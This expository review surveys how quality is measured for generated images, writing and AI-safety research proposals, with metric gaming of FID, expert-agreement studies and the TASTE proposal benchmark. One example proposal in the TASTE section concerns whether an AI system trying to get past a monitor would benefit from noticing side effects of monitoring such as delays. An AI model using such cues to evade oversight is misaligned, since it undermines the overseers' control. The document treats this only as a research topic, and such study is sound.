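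This average makes generators look much less impressive. REPA-E has an FID of 1.17, apparently better than real photographs, but an FDr⁶ of 3.04. Yang and colleagues' best generator at the standard image size has an FDr⁶ of 1.89. Its six ratios are very uneven, however:

| Network | Ratio to validation photographs |
|---|---|
| MAE | 0.35 |
| Inception | 0.46 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.57 |
| DINOv2 | 1.74 |
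| SigLIP | 2.46 |
| CLIP | 5.77 |

For three of the networks, the generated images still score as closer to the training set than real photographs do. CLIP contributes half of the total, so adding or removing one network could change the score a lot. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that each ratio still compares only means and covariances. They don't regard FDr⁶ as a replacement for human evaluation.

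### Training a generator to lower FID

Researchers had long used FID to choose between generators, but training a generator directly on it seemed impractical. A training algorithm must calculate how a small change to the generator would affect the score, and FID needs tens of thousands of images. When Yang and colleagues calculated FID from batches of 1,024 images, the estimates were so noisy that training made the generator worse, raising its FID from 3.31 to 3.84.

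FD-loss keeps running averages of the mean and covariance over many recent batches. It uses these averages to calculate the distance, but works out the effect of changes only for the current batch. This lowered the same generator's FID from 3.31 to 0.81. A larger generator, which produces each image in a single step, reached 0.72.

The training often improved the images too. In the preference test, people preferred the retrained generators to the originals in all three families tested. Those generators had been trained with features from three networks, though, rather than with Inception alone. The choice of network made a large difference, as these results for one small generator show:

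| Networks used in training | FID | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |

Training with SigLIP more than doubled FID, but Yang and colleagues thought the resulting images had better-formed objects than those from the generator with the lowest FID. A researcher who chose by FID would have rejected the SigLIP-trained generator.

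They also trained the generator to lower FID and raise an older score based on the same network, but deliberately made the training steps too large, at 100 times the usual size. The images had unnatural colours and obvious flaws, and FDr⁶ rose to 50.66, but FID was 2.09, still better than the original generator's 3.31.

The same thing can happen without such extreme settings. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained another generator with FD-loss on Inception features. Between training steps 50,000 and 75,000, the distance between its images and real photographs fell by 29.4% when measured with Inception features but grew by 8.5% when measured with CLIP features, which were not used in training. Gao and colleagues call this Fréchet hacking, and it is an example of over-optimisation.

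They also showed that images can get visibly worse while FID improves. They left a generator unchanged and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower FID when added to all its images. The noise was plainly visible, but FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56.

Gao and colleagues blame the fixed feature networks. A generator can learn to reduce the distance measured by a network that never changes while keeping flaws that the network's features don't capture. Their remedy, AdvFD, adds another network that trains in turn with the generator. The added network adjusts its features to maximize the distance between real and generated images, and then the generator changes to reduce both that distance and the distances measured by the fixed networks.

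The extra network could increase the distance just by making its features larger. Doubling every feature quadruples the distance without revealing any new flaw in the images. Gao and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the features so that those of the real photographs always have about the same spread. Without the rescaling, training went badly wrong and FID rose to 10.69.

With it, the scores improved for all six generators tested, including scores from three networks that took no part in the training. The size of the gain varied:

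| Generator | Training method | FID | FDr⁶ | Average ratio, three unused networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-L | FD-loss | 0.77 | 3.24 | 5.46 |
| JiT-L | AdvFD | 0.73 | 2.01 | 3.20 |
| pMF-H | FD-loss | 0.77 | 1.89 | 2.69 |
| pMF-H | AdvFD | 0.74 | 1.74 | 2.50 |

On the unused networks, the improvement is 41% for JiT-L but only 7% for pMF-H. Gao and colleagues also tested, on a smaller generator, whether the extra network helps because it changes. When they added the same network but kept it fixed, FDr⁶ was 11.02, compared with 5.53 for plain FD-loss and 3.92 for AdvFD. Training longer with FD-loss didn't help either.

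These results suggest that a moving target is harder to exploit than a fixed one. But the scores from the unused networks also compare only means and covariances, so they would miss any flaw that leaves those unchanged. Gao and colleagues otherwise rely on sample images, which look cleaner with AdvFD. A blind vote like the one Yang and colleagues held would be better evidence that people see the improvement.

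### Images that don't have to look real

Many generated images are posters, logos and flyers, which do not need to look like photographs. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked professional designers to judge such images and released the results as a benchmark. It shares the name TASTE with the test of safety research proposals, but the two are unrelated, so "the designer benchmark" is a clearer name.

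Ten designers, in two groups of five, compared the work of four current image generators. For each prompt, a designer saw the four results two at a time and chose the better one in each pair. One group judged overall preference, mood, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typography. The other judged overall preference and whether the design had the requested colours, layout and text. Each of these nine criteria had its own set of 80 prompts.

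On every criterion, the designers agreed slightly more than chance would explain. Zhu and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two people rank everything identically and averages 0 when they rank at random. Tau ranged from 0.10 for colour harmony to 0.22 for whether the requested text appeared correctly, which means two designers chose the same image in only 55% to 61% of pairs. Agreement was generally higher on how well the image matched the prompt than on aesthetics, probably because a designer can check a poster's wording against the request.

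For comparison, Zhu and colleagues calculated tau for three existing datasets. It was 0.14 for people ranking sushi, 0.22 for films and 0.30 for generated images, most of which looked like photographs. They also found that the majority's preferences formed cycles (A over B, B over C, but C over A) no more often than chance would predict on any criterion. They conclude that the designers shared a weak common taste and did not form opposing camps. Five designers per group are too few to rule out camps in the wider profession. The designers also ranked each set of images only once, so we can't tell how much of their disagreement was noise.

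Zhu and colleagues then tested how often nine existing models chose the same image as the majority of the five designers. Six were general vision-language models, and three were specialised scorers of image preference or aesthetics. All nine matched the majority between 49.9% and 54.3% of the time. The best, HPSv2.1, was trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images, but those images were mainly photograph-like. LAION-Aesthetic-V2, which ignores the prompt, scored only 41.1% on whether the requested text appeared correctly. A small model trained on the designers' choices did better, at 61.1%.

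Zhu and colleagues compare these figures with 74.1% for a single designer, far above even the trained model. The designer's score is inflated because they count each designer's own vote in the majority that the designer is supposed to predict. Five people choosing at random would score 69% by this method.

A fairer comparison is between each designer and the other four, with a tie among the four counted as half. All five designers agreed on 17.3% of pairs, which scores 1. They split 4 to 1 on 36.1%, which scores 0.8, because only the dissenter is wrong. They split 3 to 2 on the remaining 46.6%. There, the three in the majority each face a tie among the other four, and the two in the minority are both wrong, which scores 0.3. The total is:

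0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 = 0.60

By this measure, a single designer predicts colleagues' choices about 60% of the time. The existing scorers are still less accurate, but the trained model is about as accurate as a designer. It probably makes different mistakes, though. It chose the wrong image in about a third of the pairs on which all five designers agreed, and was only slightly more accurate on those than on the pairs that split 3 to 2. A model that had learned what designers like should be much more accurate on the unanimous pairs.

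## How is the quality of writing measured?

Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 distinguished readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a scale of nine grades, to find out how much such readers' grades differ when nobody standardises the grading. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives.

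The readers differed a great deal. Of the 300 papers, 94% received at least seven of the nine grades, and every paper received at least five. These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because one unusual reader out of 53 is enough to add another grade to a paper's list. The median correlation between two readers, 0.31, is a better measure of agreement. If it is typical, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of nine readers a reliability of about 0.80, and the average of all 53 a reliability of about 0.96. A large panel can therefore rank student papers consistently even when its members often disagree.

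Diederich and colleagues then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together. They found a substantial core of agreement about general merit, and five "schools of thought" that accounted for most of the systematic differences in standards. Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, lists the five factors as ideas, mechanics, organisation, wording and flavour, which covers the personal qualities that come through in the writing. In a smaller study, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) had also found broad agreement and three weak groups among 20 readers of 38 essays, but they warned that the groups might be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the groups in the 1961 study, which had many more readers and papers.

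The schools explain only part of the disagreement. More than half of the variation in grades came from random error and the preferences of individual readers, which the study counts together. Separating the two would have required the readers to grade the same papers twice.

### What each method counts as good writing

Diederich later turned the factors into a rubric with eight criteria, each scored out of five. Graders weighted the scores and added them up. A rubric defines good writing as writing that meets criteria listed in advance. If one grader cares most about flavour and another about mechanics, shared weights will bring their totals closer together, but only because whoever chose the weights has already decided how much each quality counts.

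Critics have attacked the 1961 study as an attempt to simplify and standardise the evaluation of writing. Haswell replies that Diederich meant the scale to give teachers a common vocabulary for resolving their differences, and that others turned it into a way of passing and failing papers. Zou and Xu, quoted by Spangher and colleagues, also object that a rubric's dimensions are fixed at the start, while good creative work can be valuable in ways the rubric's author never anticipated.

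Blind pairwise choice measures quality by which of two texts readers prefer when they don't know who wrote them. It leaves the criteria to the readers but removes the effect of reputation, which may be large. Spangher and colleagues mention a 1975 experiment in which a writer named Ross retyped *Steps*, a novel by Jerzy Kosinski that had won the National Book Award, and submitted it under a pseudonym. The publisher Houghton Mifflin rejected it, although its staff said several of them had admired the style. That reply suggests that publishers' decisions also depend on things other than the quality of the prose.

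When quality is measured by reader votes, good writing is whatever a particular audience rewards. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used Reddit votes to assemble 43,827 pairs of stories for training reward models and another 2,480 pairs for testing them. Votes are plentiful, and people cast them without a researcher watching. But a story posted at a busy hour can collect more votes than a better one posted at night.

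Professional writers can also edit a text instead of scoring it. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, took paragraphs from published work, wrote an instruction that could have produced each one, and gave the instructions to three language models. Eighteen professional writers then edited 1,057 of the resulting paragraphs, using a list of seven kinds of flaw that included clichés and unnecessary exposition. They made 8,035 edits, or about 7.6 per paragraph. By this measure, none of the three models wrote better than the others.

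One of the paragraphs describes a father and daughter's regular visits to a Japanese restaurant, where "the hum of conversation mingles with the clinking of chopsticks". The editor's version explains that they have had dinner there for two years, since the narrator's mother died. The edit shows where the prose was weak and what would improve it. A choice between two paragraphs doesn't show either, and if both are full of clichés, the annotator can only pick the less bad one. Each edit also provides a pair for training, since the edited version is presumably better than the original. In a separate set of comparisons run to check this, experts tended to prefer paragraphs edited by writers to those edited by a model, and both to the unedited ones. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, also from 2025, develops edit-based rewards for training.

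One way to measure writing quality is to count the changes a professional editor makes, with fewer changes taken to mean better writing. This method is better at finding flaws than merit, because a dull paragraph with no clichés might need fewer changes than an ambitious one. The count also depends on how much each editor likes to change, so a developer comparing two systems should give the output of both to the same editors.

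### Trained writers and general readers

The result of a blind comparison can reverse depending on who the readers are. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) and *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) show this with the same writing experiment. Twenty-eight writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, imitated 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. For each excerpt, they received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style, and a summary of what the passage should contain.

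The researchers gave the same material to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

The 28 writers then served as expert judges. They compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which, and never judged their own work. College-educated general readers did the same, 131 of them in one paper and 516 in the other. Everyone answered two separate questions: which excerpt was better written, and which came closer to the original author's style. With the larger group of general readers, these were the shares of individual judgments that favoured the AI excerpt:

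| Question and type of AI | Expert judges | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Quality, fine-tuned models | 58% | 70% |
| Style, prompted models | 29% | 51% |
| Style, fine-tuned models | 74% | 80% |

The figures for prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues published. Those ratios look more extreme than the percentages because they are the square of the ordinary odds. For example, general readers preferred the quality of fine-tuned text 70% of the time, which gives odds of about 2.3 to 1 and an odds ratio of 5.42.

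Fine-tuning therefore reversed the experts' preference. General readers already preferred the prompted models' writing for quality, and fine-tuning strengthened that preference. One likely reason for the experts' change is that fine-tuning removed habits they disliked, such as clichés. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, experts were less likely to choose the ones the detector scored as more obviously AI-generated.

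The fine-tuning result is based on only 30 AI excerpts, one per author, each used in three pairs. The excerpts were also too short to test plot or structure, and the models are now old.

The two groups gave different reasons for their choices. General readers often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for them. Experts gave longer explanations (126 words on average, against 79) and paid more attention to narrative voice, imagery and what the characters were thinking.

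### Is expert agreement better measurement or shared schooling?

The experts also agreed with each other much more. Their kappa for quality was 0.41 on the prompted excerpts and 0.67 on the fine-tuned ones. For the group of 516, kappa for quality was 0.08 on the prompted excerpts, which means two readers chose the same excerpt only about 55% of the time. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report kappas of 0.07 to 0.22 for their 131 general readers.

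Experts' judgments of these excerpts therefore vary less than general readers' do. If we treat kappa as the reliability of a single judgment, the combined judgment of about eight general readers is as repeatable as one expert's on the prompted excerpts. Some of the difference may be due to effort. Experts earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, while the 516 general readers earned about $15 an hour.

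Hiring more general readers would reduce the scatter, but their average would settle on a mild preference for the prompted models' writing, which the experts clearly disliked. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI text. Experts and general readers have different true scores, so the choice of group determines what the test measures.

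The experts may agree partly because they learned the same rules. They were mostly between 25 and 35, lived in the United States and had attended similar programmes, where "Show, don't tell" was once a slogan. Two experts who judged an imitation of Annie Ernaux both objected that one excerpt explained too much, which breaks that rule. Readers from another literary tradition might not have minded. The experts had also written all the human excerpts, so they were comparing AI writing with the work of people trained like themselves.

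A shared dislike of AI clichés could also explain some of the agreement, but probably not most of it, because agreement on quality was higher for the fine-tuned excerpts, which had largely lost those clichés.

The 1961 study offers some evidence that expert agreement can reflect better measurement. Readers in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another. If the teachers had only been applying the conventions of their profession, lawyers should have agreed more with other lawyers than with the teachers. The teachers may have applied standards that educated people share, but more consistently. However, student essays are easier to agree on than literary prose, because most readers object to muddled organisation and bad grammar.

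Some creativity researchers define creativity by expert agreement. Spangher and colleagues quote Amabile and Pillemer, who call a product creative to the extent that expert raters independently agree that it is. Under this definition, a prejudice that all the experts share becomes part of what creativity means. A developer who wants to please literary editors may accept that, but can't use the definition to show that the editors are right.

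Experts doubted their own choices after the researchers told them which of their preferred excerpts were AI-generated. One said they had looked mainly for readability and might have chosen the easier text over the more distinctive one. A better test of whether shared schooling explains the experts' agreement would add experts with different training, such as editors of popular fiction or critics from other countries. If they agreed with the American writers about as much as those writers agree with each other, shared schooling would be a much weaker explanation.

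### Predicting readers' preferences

Developers need an automatic score that predicts these judgments because they can't pay an expert to read every story a model writes during training. On the Reddit pairs, Fein and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge among the models without special training, matched the readers' preference 73% of the time. Reward models trained on the Reddit data reached 78%. In a separate online study, the trained models' rankings of newly generated stories also matched people's preferences more closely.

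Some of that success may come from clues that have little to do with quality, as Spangher and colleagues found when they predicted how readers would receive stories on a Reddit forum.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of AI-generated texts, including fiction, poetry, scripts and advertising copy. To remove easy clues about which text was better, the researchers first screened out texts with factual errors, serious grammatical mistakes or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then scored each remaining text from 0 to 3. A competent but predictable text scored 2, and only a creative one scored 3, so the scale makes originality part of good writing. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least a point,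 and the lengths were not too different.

Existing systems did badly on these pairs:

| Type of system | Number tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models that output only a score | 4 | 52.7% on average |
| Model judges without special training | 14 | 53.9% on average |
| Reward models that reason before choosing | 3 | 50.3% to 81.8% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly learn to spot objective errors, and that judging subjective quality may require explicit reasoning. The evidence that reasoning helps is weak. The 81.8% they quote for reasoning reward models is one model's English score. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two reasoning reward models scored between 50% and 63%. Among the language models used as judges, reasoning gave no consistent advantage. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason first,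 scored 68.7%.

The results table also appears to contain an error. Two of the score-only models, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have the same English accuracy in seven of eight genres, differ by one point in the eighth, and both average 46.8%. Two unrelated models would almost never produce such similar results, so somebody may have copied one row over the other. Leaving out both rows raises the average for score-only models from 52.7% to 54.7%, which is still low. But the models differ, and RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% on the English pairs, far above what guessing could plausibly produce on 1,200 pairs.

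Ying and colleagues also emphasise that each model's accuracy varied widely between genres. The most extreme scores were often on Chinese poetry, where the models ranged from 18.2% to 90.0%. Nearly all the percentages for that genre are multiples of one eleventh, so it probably contained only about 11 pairs. If so, the worst model got two right and the best got nine or ten. With 21 models tested, luck could account for much of that range.

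The texts in each pair also seem to have been loosely matched for length. In English, the standard deviation of length was 1,802 for the preferred texts and 593 for the rejected ones. These figures would be similar if the two texts in each pair were nearly the same length. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of the pairs and describes them as length-matched, so any remaining differences in length could affect its results too.

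A score of 54% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often a new human judge would choose the preferred text. If the annotators' preferences were largely a matter of taste, even a good judge would score well below 100%. The missing clues, noisier labels, or both could explain why scores are lower on WritingPreferenceBench than on LitBench.

*STORYALIGN* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick the preferred story out of four. The best existing model, GPT-4o, succeeded 66.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. For the AI-written stories, four other language models produced most of the rankings, which people then verified. People ranked the stories themselves only when those models strongly disagreed. The labels may therefore be biased towards stories that language models rank highly, which would make the task easier for a model judge.

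### Scoring creativity

An overall preference doesn't show which qualities a model judge recognises. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 stories by Reddit users and 100 by five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People and one open language model rated each story from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, without being told who wrote it.

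People rated the two sets of stories about equally on most dimensions. The model gave every AI story a 5 for creativity, so its scores could not distinguish a good AI story from a bad one. Its ratings of the human-written stories varied more, so Tutone and colleagues used those to compare its ranking with people's. They measured the match with Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings):

| Quality rated | Tau between model and human ratings |
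|---|---|
| Elaboration | 0.31 |
| Creativity | 0.23 |
| Surprise | 0.01 |

The model did best on elaboration, perhaps because length and detail are easy to detect. Its creativity ratings also seemed to measure something different from people's. People's creativity ratings were closely related to their ratings for novelty, originality and surprise, while the model's were most closely related to its ratings for elaboration and showed no relationship with surprise.

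These figures don't show how much of the mismatch comes from errors in the model's ratings. Random error in the human ratings would lower tau even for a perfect judge, and the model's average rating for surprise was 4.77 out of 5, which left little room to rank the stories. Still, a developer who trained a system on this model's creativity scores would probably get stories that are more elaborate but no more surprising.

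Simpler automatic measures did no better. The Creativity Index, which scores a text by how few of its word sequences already appear on the web, correlated at only 0.07 with human ratings of creativity. A story with an unoriginal plot can still score high on this index if its wording is new.

Most of these tests used judges from 2025 or earlier, and Tutone and colleagues used only one. Newer models do better on at least one related task. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's correlated with theirs at 0.59. Stronger models agreed more with the experts, and the weakest model's correlation was 0.43.

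Results on shorter technical texts are less encouraging. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) tested five judges, three of them frontier models, on commit messages, which are programmers' short explanations of changes to their code. All five agreed with the human ratings significantly less than a comparable human would. Even when the human raters were unanimous about how well a message described the change, the judges' agreement with them was only 0.69 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect. Neither study used literary prose, so they don't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 can tell which of two competent stories a careful reader would prefer.

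## How is scientific merit measured?

A language model can write a hundred research proposals in an afternoon. A laboratory that wants AI systems to do its safety research has to choose the few that deserve months of work, and a bad choice wastes that time and the computing budget. Automating the research therefore requires models that can tell good proposals from bad ones, or people who can do so fast enough to keep up.

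Some safety research avoids the problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Public benchmarks already measure these failures, so the agents could score each method they tried. The best methods reduced the failures significantly, and also worked on a held-out benchmark and on larger models. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls tasks like this "number-go-up tasks" and notes that people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. Developers fall back on expert judgment for questions that are hard to turn into a number, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

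### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested how repeatable expert judgment is. In 2014 its organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, divided the reviewers into two independent committees and sent about a tenth of the submissions to both. Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43 (26%). If each committee had accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 39%.

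The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with about 35% expected by chance. In both years, one committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted.

Most of the agreement on three-quarters of the papers consists of rejections, which are common. Kappa was only about 0.33 in 2014 and 0.34 in 2021, so the lower rate of disagreement in 2021 doesn't mean that reviewing had improved. It evidently hadn't got worse either, despite the conference's enormous growth. For comparison, two judges making pairwise comparisons get a kappa of 0.33 when they agree on about 67% of pairs.

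*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisited the 2014 papers and estimated that half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. The scores did not correlate with later citations among accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers that eventually appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. The difference between accepted and rejected papers may be partly due to the narrow range of scores among accepted papers, which weakens any correlation. Citations are also a doubtful measure of merit.

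Even people who know the work well disagree about its merit. In a survey at the 2021 conference, authors with several submissions ranked their own papers by scientific contribution. Co-authors who ranked the same papers disagreed about the order roughly a third of the time.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

A proposal describes what someone intends to do, so its reviewers don't have the results that conference reviewers can look at. The TASTE benchmark shows how much harder this makes proposals to judge.

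Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to a four-month fellowship programme at Anthropic. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, infer what question might have led to each one, and they added some questions of their own. The model then wrote new proposals for addressing the questions. After several rounds of selection, 45 questions remained, with three proposals each. One proposal is to study whether an AI system trying to get past a monitor would benefit from noticing side effects of the monitoring, such as delays.

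Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). Four researchers read each set of three proposals. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement only between researchers who had not discussed the proposals with each other. Partners who merely talked each other round therefore couldn't raise the figure. For proposals that answered the same question, these were the agreement rates:

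| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, experienced researchers agreed about which proposal was better barely more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Discussion did not improve agreement overall. Agreement was clearly above chance only for judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion.

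Baig and colleagues conclude that discussion adds information, noting that averaging the two partners' original scores without discussion gave only 57% for the strong-confidence judgments. But the evidence is thin. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, and the differences from 57% and 59% could be luck. One researcher supplied 30 of the comparisons and agreed with others on 62% of them, against 59% for all of their original judgments. In favour of the conclusion, agreement was higher for all seven researchers who had any strong-confidence judgments after discussion, though one had only two.

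Discussion probably helps with some disagreements because it can correct mistakes that averaging only dilutes. Baig and colleagues recorded the conversations and had a language model classify the main cause of 129 disagreements. In 17% of them, a researcher had misread the proposal. In another 9%, one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6%, both found the text confusing.

Other disagreements remain after discussion. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. An experiment could in principle settle these disagreements, but nobody had run one. In 21%, the researchers weighted importance, novelty and practicality differently. For example, one researcher liked a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to break its rules) leave traces in the model, because it was a simple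 first step. The partner thought it lacked novelty, and they kept their rankings after discussing it.

A drawback of discussion is that partners' judgments are no longer independent. If one researcher persuades the other of something false, both scores contain the same error. If partners always gave identical scores after discussion, four ratings from two pairs would contain no more information than two independent ratings. For the story ratings in the earlier example, that would cut the reliability of the average from 0.57 to 0.40. Discussion may still be worthwhile if it removes enough mistakes from each rating, but a developer who puts discussed scores into the Spearman-Brown formula as if they were independent will overestimate their reliability.

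### What filtering does to the labels

To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. The two proposals could come from different questions, and each proposal could appear in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 of the 135 proposals. They used that researcher's preference as the correct answer for each pair.

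Other researchers agree with these answers an estimated 77% of the time. For many pairs, nobody outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so the estimate compares scores that may come from different people. Some people score more harshly than others, which adds noise. Where the same outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but this covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

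Filtering out contested pairs makes the labels more precise without improving anyone's judgment. If researchers agree on 90% of the clear pairs and 50% of the contested ones, and 40% of all pairs are clear, overall agreement is 66%. Discarding the contested pairs raises it to 90%. This is reasonable because a test needs trustworthy answers. But the score then describes a model's performance only on clear pairs, and a laboratory choosing between real proposals will also face contested ones.

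TASTE requires a two-point gap between the proposals in a pair, so on a five-point scale it never tests whether a model can choose between two proposals that both score 4 or above. A model that did well on it could be trusted to throw out weak proposals, which is useful when a model has written a hundred proposals, but its ability to choose among the best five would be untested. The NeurIPS results suggest that human judgment is also weakest at choosing among the best.

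The 77% agreement also depends on four proposals that appear in ten pairs each. Without them, 52 pairs remain and agreement falls to about 70%. Baig and colleagues checked their filters on the same ratings they used to build the benchmark, so agreement might be somewhat lower on new ratings.

Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 answers. Their colleagues' agreement suggests that the answers aren't merely personal, but any preference peculiar to those two strongly influences which model scores well. All ten researchers came from two organisations, so a view common in that community would look like consensus.

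### How well models judge the proposals

Baig and colleagues gave each of 19 models the researchers' instructions and two proposals, and asked it to predict which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate, at 60%. The others ranged from 41% to 59%.

With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so Fable 5's 60% is only narrowly above chance. It was also the best score of 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have reached 60% about half the time. However, Fable 5's score rose with more reasoning, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, and it rose by the same amount when the model scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats. This is some evidence of real ability, though both formats used the same pairs.

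The ranking of the models means little because it changes with the question asked. When Baig and colleagues asked the models for their own preference instead of a prediction, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, overtaking Fable 5, which stayed at 60%.

Sarah Wang reran TASTE with newer models in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. A model that guesses will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so a score slightly below 50% doesn't show that a model has the wrong taste. But there is no sign that the newer models' progress on other tasks has carried over to this one.

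Some of the models' errors are systematic. Researchers and models received the same instructions to judge each proposal on its merits and not on how well it answered the question, but the models often ignored them. When both proposals answered the same question, 16 of the 19 models scored below 50%, and Fable 5 scored 31%. Hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points on average for the five models that Baig and colleagues examined most closely. There are only 18 such pairs, but the effect makes sense, since developers train models to favor answers that do what the user asked.

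The models also seem to weigh the merits of a proposal differently from the researchers. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable (easier to complete) and more novel. The models' importance ratings correlated with their own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83), but only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty ratings correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51), but hardly at all with their own. So the models could recognise a quality that the researchers valued, but didn't count it in a proposal's favour.

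Some models did better when given examples of the researchers' past scores. Kimi K3, for example, went from 59% to 66%. The models' explanations suggest that they were learning about the researchers rather than about research. In one, a model called a researcher a "conservative scorer" who marked down proposals that relied on synthetic data. Knowing this may help a model predict the researcher's next score, but it does little to help it find good research.

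Filtering the proposals beforehand may also have lowered the models' scores. Opus 4.6 had already chosen the best of each batch of four, and other automatic selection followed. This removed most of the weak proposals that a model could easily recognise before the researchers saw any. A model choosing from unfiltered proposals might do better than these scores suggest, especially if its judgment resembles that of Opus 4.6.

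Another objection is that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time. The researchers spent 90 minutes reading and 60 minutes discussing each group of 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. The models typically produced no more than a few thousand tokens. A mentor committing two people to a four-month project would probably look up earlier work and think for longer. TASTE therefore compares quick human impressions, improved by discussion, with quick model impressions. Nobody has tested whether more time would raise agreement between researchers by removing misreadings or reveal deeper disagreements about what matters.

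In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also entered two proposals, picked from 40 that a model had written, in the fellowship's selection round without telling the selectors. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. None of the selectors noticed that a model had written them. Baig and colleagues take the result partly as a sign that models can produce good proposals and partly as a sign that hurried reviewers can't judge proposals well.

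### Reviewers' scores and journals' decisions

Because expert judgments of proposals are expensive and noisy, other researchers have looked for proxies for merit in existing records, such as peer reviews. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SoundnessBench from 1,099 real research proposals, using reviewers' assessments to label each one for methodological soundness. A model has to judge whether a proposed method is viable before anyone spends time and computing power on it.

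The reviewers and the model may not be judging the same thing. If a reviewer marked down a finished paper for having too few trials, that fault may not appear in the proposal, in which case even a perfect judge of proposals would miss it. For 327 of the proposals, Ho and colleagues collected expert judgments based on the proposal alone, which lets us compare them with the reviewers' judgments of the finished papers. Soundness is also only part of merit, because a careful study of a trivial question can be sound.

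Journals' decisions depend on both the soundness of the work and a judgment of how interesting it is. In March 2026, Gong, Li and Zhou reported that language models fine-tuned on these decisions were better at judging research than frontier models and panels of experts.

This result could mean that the models learned to recognise merit, but a model could also outperform a small panel without learning anything that editors don't already know. Each decision reflects the opinions of a few reviewers and an editor, and contains a lot of random error. Training on thousands of decisions can average out much of that error, which a small panel can't do.

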